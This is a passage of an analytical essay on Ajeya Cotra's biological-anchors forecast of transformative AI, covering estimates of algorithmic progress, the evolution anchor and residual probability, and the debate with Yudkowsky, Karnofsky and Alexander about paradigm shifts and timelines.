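| Cotra, medium horizon | Transformative model | 1.4× | 24 months | 20 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 16 months | 13 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2.8× | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |
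| Epoch AI, best guess | General capability | 10× | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Artificial Analysis score | 60× | 2 months | 1.7 years |

### Correcting the rate without correcting the cap

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with trends measured by Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten applies the same comparison to Cotra. Both forecasters' assumptions about spending and the price of compute were close to the measured trends, but they assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0-fold. That difference accounts for about three quarters of the amount by which they underestimated yearly growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's figure matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so it probably does not confirm that estimate independently.

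Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to AlexNet being an easy target, where researchers had already found the easy improvements, and says that progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown's evidence on this is mixed. The harder ImageNet target gave almost the same halving time as the easier one, but translation gave a much shorter one. Cotra's own adjustment also contributed to the error. A threefold yearly gain means a halving time of 7.6 months. Starting from ImageNet instead roughly doubled that to 16 months, and Cotra then chose a slower rate, which doubled it again to about 32 months.

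According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox found that the new trends in compute and algorithms alone moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2030 by also using a much lower compute requirement, based on an estimate that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

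In Cotra's model, the caps limit the effect of a faster rate. Improving threefold a year, algorithms take 6.3 years to reach a cap of three orders of magnitude, so under the medium-horizon hypothesis they would have reached it during 2026. The training run would still be far from affordable then. On Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending, a dollar buys about 10^20 FLOP in 2045 and the largest budget is about $256 billion. That budget buys 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP, almost exactly what the run needs after the full thousandfold reduction. The run therefore becomes affordable in about 2045 whether algorithms reached the cap in 2026 or in 2040.

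Without a cap, a threefold yearly gain would make the same run affordable in about 2033. These dates assume constant progress up to the cap. Cotra's curves level off earlier, so a faster rate would bring her date forward somewhat even with the cap in place. But Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, and for the medium-horizon hypothesis this can be true only if the correction includes the cap. A new rate is much easier to defend than a new cap, because researchers can measure the rate of progress but have never observed a cap.

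### Why cheaper language models may not mean a cheaper transformative model

All these measurements cover systems that developers have already built. To apply them to Cotra's requirement, a forecaster has to assume that the compute needed to train a transformative model falls at a similar rate. In her formula for the neural network hypotheses, the horizon length multiplies everything else, so a method that halves the product of the other terms halves the total at any horizon. But a method that works for predicting text may not work when one data point is nine hours of activity.

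Much of the measured gain may come from better data, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better algorithms. Developers now filter web text heavily and pay for large amounts of material aimed at the skills they want. This reduces the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but it helps with a transformative task only if somebody can produce equally good data for that task. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally useful elsewhere, which is close to Cotra's original reason for slowing the rates. Epoch AI thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

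Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, is a bigger problem for some of the highest estimates. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, using about 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match a level of capability that another model has already reached, whereas Cotra's forecast is about the first model to reach it. Distillation probably does not explain all of the fast progress, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very high rates.

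Other omissions make the measured rates too low. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out gains from later training and from better ways of using a finished model. Their measure would also miss a method that shortened the horizon of a long task, because they measured next-word prediction, where feedback is already immediate. Such a method could cut Cotra's compute requirement by several orders of magnitude without changing a model's error in predicting Wikipedia text.

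The gain from a method can also depend on the size of the training run. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the past decade's progress might give only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, and that most of the much larger gain at the frontier comes from a few changes that work better at scale. But many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. Of the models in Ho and colleagues' data with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Cotra's medium-horizon median is more than 12 orders of magnitude above the top of that range.

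## The need for new methods as a higher requirement or leftover probability

Reducing the compute needed for training matters only if the method would work with enough compute. Cotra thought the methods of 2020 probably would, but she allowed for being wrong by giving some probability to hypotheses that require enormous amounts of compute and by leaving a residual 10% outside all six hypotheses.

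### Doubt as weight on expensive hypotheses

Both allowances come from two cumulative judgements. Cotra puts about 90% probability on the evolution hypothesis, or one that requires less compute, working with 2020 architectures and algorithms, and about 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis or a less demanding one. The evolution hypothesis gets the 10% difference. The long-horizon hypothesis gets 15%, which is what remains of the 80% after 65% goes to the four less demanding hypotheses. The 80% is a rough figure, and Cotra can see how someone would put it closer to a third, though not much lower.

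If the long-horizon estimate turns out too low, she expects one of two explanations, or a mixture. One is that optimisation has a fundamental limit. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in small steps, in whichever direction reduces the error. It can stop at a local minimum, where no small change helps even though much better settings exist elsewhere. If astronomically many bad minima surround every transformative model, gradient descent would keep getting stuck, and so might any method researchers could devise in a few years.

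The other explanation is that the method works but her estimates are too low. The model might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the brain, the brain might compute far more than she thinks, or training might take far more than ten data points per parameter.

Cotra saw no strong reason to be confident in either. Simple variants of gradient descent had already produced many useful skills, including language modelling, which many transformative tasks would draw on. The models of 2020 had not clearly shown that they could learn new skills quickly, but her framework predicts that failure for networks smaller than a mouse's brain. This reply is fair but weak, because a limit on optimisation would have produced the same failure.

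Later evidence favours her. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2026 scaling laws had mostly held and models could do tasks that take people hours. Those models still learn by gradient descent, though with many refinements developed after 2020.

The evolution hypothesis covers the cases where the long-horizon estimate fails badly. It assumes that human-designed methods need almost as much compute as simulating natural selection from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. Developers could use the 10^41 FLOP in several ways. They could train a model a hundred times larger than Cotra's central estimate on the usual amount of data for its size, which would be an ordinary training run with more compute. They could also train a smaller model on far more data than current trends suggest, or let the model grow during training, as brains did over evolutionary history. Researchers might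 fall back on rerunning natural selection if gradient descent failed.

### Whether more compute can stand in for a new method

Cotra puts all these cases on one scale of FLOP, and so treats "this needs a new method" as a version of "this needs more compute with the old one". Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, gives an argument for this by imagining a Victorian scientist who forecasts space travel from trends in ships. When told that ships cannot reach space, the scientist replies that you could always stand one on its end and climb it, so all later inventions are just more efficient ships.

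The equivalent for AI is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every program that might be generating its observations. No finite computer can run AIXI exactly, but a finite computer with an enormous amount of compute could run a bounded version. On this view, every later method counts as algorithmic progress because it reduces the compute required.

The argument is valid, but it allows so much compute that it can't help estimate when AI will arrive. Suppose the fallback is to test every possible program as long as the human genome, or six billion bits. There are 2^6,000,000,000 such programs, or about 10^1,800,000,000, while Cotra's most compute-intensive hypothesis has a median of 10^41 FLOP. Someone who thinks AI needs a new method is unlikely to dispute that exhaustive search would also work, because nobody will ever run it.

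The evolution hypothesis is a fallback that needs much less compute, and such a search has succeeded once, in evolution itself. It makes the two claims equivalent if researchers could set up the search. Even then, the claims lead to different forecasts. If the only obstacle is too little compute, every fall in chip prices brings the training run closer, and the requirement can decline gradually, as it does in Cotra's model. If an idea is missing, extra chips help little until someone has it, and the requirement may then drop by many orders of magnitude at once.

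The two cases would also produce different evidence. In the first, larger models would keep improving but fall short of transformative ability, while in the second, improvement would stop at some level however large the model. A forecaster could therefore learn from the results of increasingly large training runs which kind of doubt was justified, and should adjust the weights accordingly.

Cotra wanted a single scale because, as she told Filan, opinion about timelines was artificially split. Some people noticed that a computer as powerful as the brain was already cheap and expected general AI any day, while others thought deep learning could not produce it and guessed something like 70 years. She wanted distributions with one peak, and her report fills the middle by describing training runs that need far more compute than running a brain but are not many decades away. This approach suits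 sceptics who doubt that anyone will soon have enough compute, but it misstates the position of those who think an essential idea is missing.

### The probability left over

The leftover probability covers every case in which no hypothesis works in any form, even if researchers have the data and training environments they need. It includes cases where a training run would succeed only with far more compute than the evolution estimate, and cases where no amount of compute would be enough. Cotra estimates it at about 10%. She thinks someone could defend 25% but does not see how anyone would defend 50% or more, though she adds that she may be missing relevant arguments.

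She has no way to estimate how much compute this case would take, so the chart of her combined distribution includes a seventh curve for it, which she calls a "dummy distribution". Without that curve, her plotting software would scale up the other six until they accounted for all of the probability. The dummy curve's position on the chart means nothing, and the curve isn't used to calculate the dates.

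When calculating dates, Cotra assumes that nobody will develop TAI by 2100 if the compute requirement exceeds that of the evolution hypothesis. TAI would need a breakthrough in this residual case, so the assumption rules out such a breakthrough this century. This is her only explicit treatment of later breakthroughs, since the halving times and caps cover only incremental progress. Epoch AI lists the neglect of new paradigms among the report's limitations, although its example, optical computing, is a change in hardware.

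Cotra calls the assumption "somewhat conservative". That seems too mild for an eighty-year forecast, since nobody had built a general-purpose electronic computer eighty years before 2020. If a breakthrough that made TAI feasible had a 1% chance of arriving each year, the chance of getting one by 2100 would be 55%. This would raise the forecast for 2100 by at most 5.5 percentage points with a residual of 10%, or nearly 14 points with a residual of 25%. The increase could be smaller because developers would still have to afford the run that the breakthrough made possible.

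### Cotra's case for a small residual

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, values the method mainly for setting limits on when TAI might arrive. He treats the long-horizon and evolution runs as extreme milestones that developers will probably be able to afford this century. Such a limit is only as reliable as the claim that a run on that scale would work, so it depends on the leftover probability being small. Cotra offers three reasons to think it is.

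Cotra's first example is AlphaStar, whose entire training run used about 10^23 FLOP. On one of her estimates, the brains of our ancestors together performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP every second, so the training run used as much compute as about three hundredths of a second of evolution. If human methods were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Yet it could play StarCraft at a professional level. She makes the same argument about object recognition and motor control, where models had made substantial progress with vastly less compute than evolution used.

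The gap in compute between evolution and AlphaStar would remain even after a big correction for the differences between them. A correction is needed because evolution selected whole animals that could feed, escape predators and reproduce, while AlphaStar played one game with a clear winner and began its training by imitating human players. Bees appeared more than 100 million years ago, after evolution had already used most of its 10^41 FLOP. If only a millionth of that total went into skills like AlphaStar's, evolution still used a trillion times more compute than AlphaStar did.

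So the comparison is strong evidence that researchers can beat natural selection when they can write down a score and get feedback within minutes. It is much weaker evidence about abilities such as learning an unfamiliar field quickly, which a doubter would expect existing methods to miss and for which nobody in 2020 had a comparable success.

Cotra also argues that researchers could improve on natural selection because it wastes compute. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its habitat can support, not on what would make the search efficient. Fitness is also a noisy signal, since a fast learner may die young by bad luck. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of the report, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that he cut the weight on the evolution hypothesis to 3%.

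*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects corrections that would raise or lower the anchor's estimate. One upward correction is for the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth after unusually little search, since any species able to ask how long intelligence took to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Ege Erdil put this possible correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the median to 10^47 FLOP.

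Other corrections account for simulating the environment, which Cotra's 10^41 FLOP leaves out. Nuño Sempere's estimates of the computation this would take were too small to change the total. Simulating every molecule on Earth would take about 10^60 FLOP, but a search for intelligence probably wouldn't need that much detail. Erdil calculated how much computation all the sunlight reaching Earth could power at the best efficiency physics allows, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated this with the efficiency of a human brain or body and got 2 to 6 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure.

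Cotra does not quantify her savings, so they are hard to weigh against a correction of six orders of magnitude. She has also already used them, when she left the evolution median at 10^41 partly as an "easy fudge" for computation she had omitted, such as that for the precursors of neurons and for simulating DNA. If the savings offset those omissions, they cannot also be a reason to expect the true requirement to fall below the evolution estimate.

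Finally, Cotra doubts that even experts could be justified in saying confidently that a run of 10^41 FLOP would fail, because most of them never consider a run that large. Such a run is almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, and it would allow a model more than 10^8 times larger than the models of the time, trained on much more data than existing trends call for.

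This is a good reason not to count every machine learning sceptic's view as evidence for the residual, because someone can be very pessimistic about affordable models and have no opinion about this one. But if nobody has thought about such a run, nobody is in a good position to say confidently that it would succeed either. The argument alone is as compatible with a residual of 50% as with one of 10%.

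Jennifer Lin's review of the report raises a different doubt, about whether anyone could set up a rerun of evolution. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Lin lists three things this would need besides the brains: a complex environment, a space of architectures, and simulated bodies to connect the two. Lin did not expect the environment to be a technological bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality. Cotra's arguments are mostly about how much compute a search would take, so they do little to answer this doubt. On the evidence available in 2020, a leftover probability of 25% seems at least as well supported as 10%.

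### What ten points of doubt do to the forecast

A forecaster more doubtful than Cotra might move ten percentage points from the medium-horizon hypothesis to the residual, giving each 20%. By 2100, algorithmic progress has cut the median medium-horizon requirement to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. In Epoch AI's summary, the price of compute levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude, at which point a dollar buys about 10^23 FLOP. A budget of $2 trillion, or 1% of a $200 trillion economy, then buys 2 × 10^35 FLOP, nearly 7,000 times the median requirement.

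Even with a wide distribution around that median, the run is perhaps 95% likely to be affordable by 2100. The ten points therefore contributed about 9.5 points to Cotra's 78% chance of TAI by 2100. In the residual they contribute nothing, so the chance falls to about 69%. The forecast for 2050 falls by less, from 47% to roughly 41%, because the medium-horizon run has only a moderate chance of being affordable by then.

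Moving the same ten points to the evolution hypothesis lowers the forecast probability for 2100 by about half as much. The median evolution run would then need 10^36 FLOP, five times what the $2 trillion would buy, but the distribution spans so many orders of magnitude that the chance of affording the run is still roughly even.

| Change to Cotra's weights | Approximate chance of TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|
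| None | 78% |
| 10 points from medium horizon to evolution | 74% |
| 10 points from evolution to the residual | 73% |
| 10 points from medium horizon to the residual | 69% |
| Residual raised to 25%, all hypotheses reduced in proportion | 65% |
| One third on long horizon or cheaper, 42% on evolution, 25% in the residual | 51% |
| Residual raised to 50%, all hypotheses reduced in proportion | 43% |

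The row that ends at 51% combines the most doubtful values that Cotra describes as defensible. She considered these values separately and never endorsed combining them. Together they put the median at about the end of the century, later than 2080, which she treated as the latest plausible median. If the probabilities of all six hypotheses shrink in proportion, the chance by 2100 drops below 50% once the residual passes about 42%, and the model then has no median date this century. That threshold lies between the disputed residuals of 25% and 50%.

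None of these changes raises the chance of TAI by any date. Someone who doubts the methods of 2020 can move probability to a hypothesis that requires more compute and so becomes affordable later, or to the residual, where TAI does not arrive before 2100. If they also expect researchers to find a cheaper method in the 2030s, they can't express that by adding probability to a hypothesis that requires little compute, because doing so would mean that the methods of 2020, or ones within a few years' reach, were already good enough.

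Ahuja and Schmidt's list of criticisms includes the possibility that a paradigm shift could make timelines longer or shorter. Lin thought the need for one might add more than thirty years to the forecast, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, expected one to make timelines drastically shorter. Cotra's model can represent Lin's view with a larger leftover probability, but it has no setting for Yudkowsky's.

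## A new method that arrives before the old one pays off

Cotra considers the possibility that someone might find a different way to build TAI before her training run becomes affordable. Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, quotes that part of her report at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. The passage is about how to interpret her numbers and doesn't change them.

### Any cheaper route comes first

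Cotra reasons that by the time somebody can afford the training run, somebody will plausibly have built TAI that way or more cheaply. Suppose the run needs 10^33 FLOP and becomes affordable in 2050. If researchers discover a method in 2035 that needs only 10^28 FLOP, TAI arrives earlier. If they discover one that needs 10^38, nobody uses it and the date stays at 2050. New methods can only bring the date forward, so Cotra's probability of TAI by any given year should be too low.

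Karnofsky calls this a soft upper bound on the arrival of TAI. The bound is soft because the big run might fail, or might take years to set up after the compute becomes affordable. Cotra applies the argument to a program from a paradigm unrelated to modern machine learning, and to many separate technologies that together transform the economy.

She adds that each of her six hypotheses covers the training run she describes and a broad range of unknown routes of similar difficulty. If the 5% probability she gives the lifetime hypothesis already includes unknown low-compute routes, those routes can't also be a reason to think the forecast is too late. That argument then applies only to methods that the researchers of 2020 could not have found within a few years.

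### Too high for 2025, too low for 2075

Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of TAI in the near term, around 2025. Even if the compute was affordable by then, developers might not have had time to build datasets, test the system's robustness and satisfy regulators. She expected the model to understate the chance around 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to TAI by then.

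A formula shows how the two errors can offset each other. Let A be the chance that the compute is affordable by some year, R the chance that everything else is ready by then if the compute is affordable, and N the chance that somebody has built TAI by a new route by then. If the new route is independent of the old one, the chance of TAI is 1 − (1 − A × R)(1 − N). In the table, the first column of percentages is Cotra's and the next two are invented for illustration.

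| By year | Compute affordable (A) | Everything else ready (R) | New route (N) | Chance of TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| 2050 | 47% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 2100 | 78% | 95% | 40% | 84% |

Cotra did no calculation of this kind. She called the output a "rough central estimate" and acknowledged that she was mentally combining many considerations that a more careful analysis would separate. Some of her technical advisers still thought the probabilities were somewhat low, partly because they gave more weight to the hypotheses that require less compute.

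Karnofsky also discounts the probabilities because he thinks anyone forecasting something so dramatic has a burden of proof. He would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would put the probability at 60–65%, but here he says 50%. This discount offsets an argument about what researchers will discover, but it is based on how much evidence a startling claim needs, so the two effects may not be the same size.

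### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, and he wrote Open Philanthropy's lines himself. He discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, which is close enough to TAI for this dispute.

Yudkowsky first argues that Cotra's parameters probably describe the wrong method. Her central case is a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained with about 10^13 rounds of gradient descent. He doubts that the makers of AGI will do this or a faster version of it. He reasons that knowledge of how to build AI accumulates, that thirty years is long enough for big changes in a heavily researched field, and that developers are looking for the cheapest method. He expects that if AGI arrives in 2040, it will come from a method Cotra doesn't know how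 to use. Researchers may already know the method if AGI arrives in 2025, but then her calculation was wrong for another reason.

The next premise is that different methods use compute in different ways, so knowing how much one method needs doesn't help much in estimating how much another needs. Yudkowsky compares this with electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently cells and chips use energy. He thinks Cotra's comparison seems better only because people know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation.

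Yudkowsky then turns to past forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and projected that a supercomputer would match it by about 2010, bringing strong AI. A supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. That omission is obvious now but wasn't in 1988, when a programmer wrote a chess program, perhaps tuned a few values, and ran it. Once AI moved to methods with an enormous training phase, his number was the wrong one to estimate. Around 2006 somebody else estimated the computation in all of evolution at about 10^43 operations, which Yudkowsky thought far too high. These examples suggest that a change of method can make a forecast wrong in either direction.

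Karnofsky disputes each step. He points out that Cotra explicitly allows for other paradigms, though he agrees that AI development may look dramatically different by the time TAI arrives. He would take a forecast in watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and reached insect-like ability at roughly an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure had the same properties. He thinks compute roughly meets that standard. This is a good reason to prefer compute to watts, but most of the evidence for it comes from neural networks, so it applies less to other methods.

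Karnofsky also thinks Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looks impressive for a technology with no roadmap, and more so to anyone who expects AGI soon. By that standard, Moravec's record is a poor argument against biological anchors. But it shows only that such a forecast can come within a few decades of the truth, and a few decades is most of the gap between Cotra's median and Yudkowsky's expectations.

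### Running the model backwards

Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the model already allows for better methods, because the compute requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers by applying that rate to the past. If all progress fits inside it, he says, researchers should have been able to do the following:

- match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice its compute and only methods from before the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind current language models;
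- play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the 2016 system, but only the technology of 2006;
- reproduce any deep learning result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times the compute.

He finds these claims implausible because the methods of 2006 couldn't make good use of the extra compute. That year, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just starting to show how to train a network with several layers by first training them one at a time. Networks with a dozen layers still didn't work, and making networks wider helped little.

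In 2007, one of the best-known machine learning problems was the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. The leading entry that year averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. Today, someone with enough compute for 107 models would train one larger model, but in 2007 there was no standard way to get better results from that much extra compute.

A faster rate only partly answers this. With the halving time of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues later measured, the factor between 2006 and 2021 rises from about 50 to nearly three million. That is more believable for some tasks, such as Go, where Hernandez and Brown guessed a factor of 1,000 even for DQN, a method from 2013. But if 2006 methods stop improving at some size, three million times the compute doesn't help either.

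Cotra could reply that her halving times cover only incremental progress, so they never implied that the methods of 2006 could do these things. Deep learning would count as one of the breakthroughs she treats separately. Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent doesn't make this argument and only insists that the model fits the past well. But the next thirty years may contain breakthroughs too, and her yearly decline leaves them out. If she needs breakthroughs to explain 2006 to 2020, she must either give a reason to expect none before 2050 or rely on the soft upper bound to account for them.

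### Whether the bound holds

Yudkowsky's opponent asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that it does only if the architecture can produce human-level intelligence at all, and he thinks it probably can't. He suspects that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model and trained with existing techniques, would mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

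The opponent then finds an inconsistency between two of Yudkowsky's claims, that the big run would probably fail and that the forecast is predictably too late. If the run would work, its date is an upper bound on when AGI arrives, and a paradigm shift could bring AGI sooner. If the run would fail, its date is not an upper bound, and there is no reason to think the forecast too late rather than too early.

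He concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates two claims. He thinks the biological estimate reveals very little about when AGI will arrive, and his own separate model of AI suggests that it will come sooner than Cotra thinks. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A reader persuaded by all his arguments about methods and power consumption should become less certain of Cotra's dates, but has no reason yet to move them earlier.

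Karnofsky thinks the bound still mostly holds. He doesn't expect the exact GPT architecture to produce TAI, but he considers something fairly close to it a strong contender, given enough compute and decades to develop new ideas and training environments. The scaling laws had mostly held by 2026, which favours his view. Developers never tested Yudkowsky's exact suspicion, because they kept changing the architecture and training as they scaled up.

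Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree less about timing than the tone of their exchange suggests. Karnofsky wasn't confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, because neural networks had been a serious contender throughout the history of AI and had produced most of its breakthroughs for nearly a decade. The field may have changed paradigms more often in the past because the earlier ones were making less progress. Yudkowsky was certain that better paradigms exist but much less sure when anyone would find them. He put three question marks after his guess that AGI would have to come before about 2040 if it came from a method as inefficient as gradient descent.

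### One important idea a decade

Yudkowsky suggests a compromise for readers who insist on using biology. In 1960, the best idea available to someone with an unlimited computer might have been to rerun evolution, which would take 10^43 operations. Gradient descent has since reduced the compute needed by the most efficient known method by about ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to what is needed to run a single brain. He expects later discoveries to reduce it further, but warns against using this reasoning to forecast dates.

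Yudkowsky's illustration has ten orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress over the past sixty years, mostly in jumps. That is about 33 halvings of the compute required, or one every 1.8 years on average, which is only slightly faster than Cotra's rate for the high-compute hypotheses. They disagree more about how much progress is left. Cotra caps the gain over the next eighty years at two to five orders of magnitude.

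Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, replied to Yudkowsky that Cotra's model already works this way, because its distribution moves towards the lifetime anchor as new ideas arrive. But he thought it moved too slowly. He thought a halving every two and a half years seemed right for incremental progress, but that the most important ideas, which arrive roughly once a decade, should make the overall rate faster.

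Suppose an important idea cuts the compute requirement a hundredfold. At Kokotajlo's rate, ordinary progress cuts it 16-fold per decade, so adding one such idea per decade makes the reduction 1,600-fold, equivalent to a halving every 11 months. But if these ideas arrive at random, averaging one a decade, a given decade has a 37% chance of bringing none, in which case the requirement falls only 16-fold, and a 26% chance of bringing at least two, in which case it falls at least 160,000-fold. A smooth rate matches the average on a logarithmic scale but misses the 10,000-fold difference between a decade with no such idea and a decade with two. Kokotajlo accepted something like this in a later reply, saying that breakthroughs make progress faster overall but really hard to predict.

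Cotra's caps may be too low, but a forecaster can't simply remove them and extend the faster rate to 2100. Eight ideas by then, each cutting the compute requirement a hundredfold, would lower the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to 3 × 10^18, far less than AlphaStar used.

Kokotajlo also argued that if current methods have a 50% chance of being enough, significantly better ones should have a chance well above 50%. On this view, the probability that the methods won't work at all should shrink with each major discovery. In Cotra's model, it stays at 10% until 2100.

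### Whether a paradigm shift happened

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten concludes that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Alexander had understood him to mean a discovery that did not fit into "algorithmic progress", like the change between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when people could. Instead, AI improved through giant data centres and better methods whose effect forecasters could express as a multiple of compute. In his account, the framework was sound, and the main error was in one parameter, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

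Alexander sees only two sudden bends in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, before Cotra wrote her report. Around 2024, the length of the tasks AI systems could handle began growing faster, when developers found that models do better if they spend more compute working through a problem before they answer. He calls this interesting but too small to count as a paradigm shift, and notes that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring. The last point is an odd defence of the model, because a discovery that improves AI through a quantity missing from the forecast is roughly what Yudkowsky warned about. Such a discovery is unimportant only if its effect is small.

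Yudkowsky considers his 2021 essay clearly correct in retrospect. He has also objected to attempts to save the framework by choosing better parameters. Kokotajlo recalls changing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky takes the method's ability to produce either 2030 or 2050 as a sign that people start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

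Much of this disagreement is about how to count the same discoveries. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, they improve 243-fold over five years rather than 3.7-fold, which is about 65 times more than expected. Alexander attributes the extra progress to a faster yearly rate and concludes that the predicted rate was wrong. Someone else could attribute it to one or two major discoveries on top of the slow progress Cotra predicted, and conclude that new methods had overtaken the forecast.

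The two descriptions give the same total for 2020 to 2025 but different forecasts for the next five years. Algorithms improve another 243-fold by 2030 if threefold a year is the normal rate, but only 3.7-fold if the extra gain came from one-time discoveries.

Yudkowsky counts smaller changes as paradigm shifts than Alexander does. His example is mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input. He doubted that it would lead anywhere, and said that if it did, he would place it well within deep learning. But he wrote that even a small shift like this would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut computing costs by more than half in two years. A threefold gain every year more than meets that standard. Methods can therefore have improved too fast for the forecast, as Yudkowsky argued, even if Alexander is right that deep learning continued without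 a revolution.

Yudkowsky also wrote that by 2040 somebody would surely say that everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that nobody could know in advance which trend that person would choose. This is a fair warning about any correction that uses rates measured afterwards, though it applies less well here because people singled out the rate of algorithmic progress early. Cotra said it was the parameter she had researched least. According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn predicted faster algorithmic progress with only two more years of data, and objected to Cotra's use of a single fixed value for it. When the imaginary opponent in Yudkowsky's essay mentioned the halving time, Yudkowsky joked that he had been wondering which adjustable parameter made the answer come out at thirty years.

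Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a more general argument that AGI would arrive before the 2050s, because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would have decades to find something better. Alexander thinks deep learning has paid off quickly. The argument is persuasive that a forecast of the 2050s was too late, but it leaves out the case in which deep learning stalls and its replacement takes longer than expected.

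### How long the next discovery might take

Many people now use that remaining case as a reason not to worry, arguing that large language models (LLMs) can't become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it must therefore be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument and disputes the third.

He asks how far back researchers would have to go in the development of current AI. His landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a simple layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Most sceptics think the field went wrong with LLMs. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AGI may still use deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine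 deep learning with something else.

Alexander estimates the wait for another discovery of the same size using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted some time will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, if the last such discovery was t years ago, the chance of waiting more than another r years is t ÷ (t + r). Setting this to 75%, which leaves a one-in-four chance of a discovery within r years, gives r = t ÷ 3, which matches his figures.

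| Discovery as large as | Years since (in 2026) | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and LLMs | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander quotes only the 25% and 50% figures, which are enough for his main point. Somebody who thinks AGI needs another discovery as large as deep learning should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. But the same rule gives a 25% chance that it takes more than 48 years, so the rule also allows for the long timelines that sceptics expect.

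The answer depends heavily on which discoveries count as equally large. If the reasoning methods of 2024 are in the same class as the transformer, the median wait is two years. The rule also only estimates when some discovery of a given size will arrive, while AGI may need a particular one, or several in a row. A sceptic who thinks the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, would not expect an equally impressive advance in something else to provide it.

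One objection Alexander answers is that researchers find the easy discoveries first, so each new one should take longer. He replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which has tended to keep the gaps between discoveries roughly constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. He expects AI systems to speed up the search further, so he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. This is plausible while the field keeps growing, though his own list includes a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning.

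The other objection is that a new paradigm would take years to reach full strength. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist, so a frontier lab could quickly give a method invented in 2030 enough compute for a brain-sized model. His argument holds if the new method runs well on the same chips. A method that learns from long experience in the world might still have to wait to gather that experience, however many chips are available.

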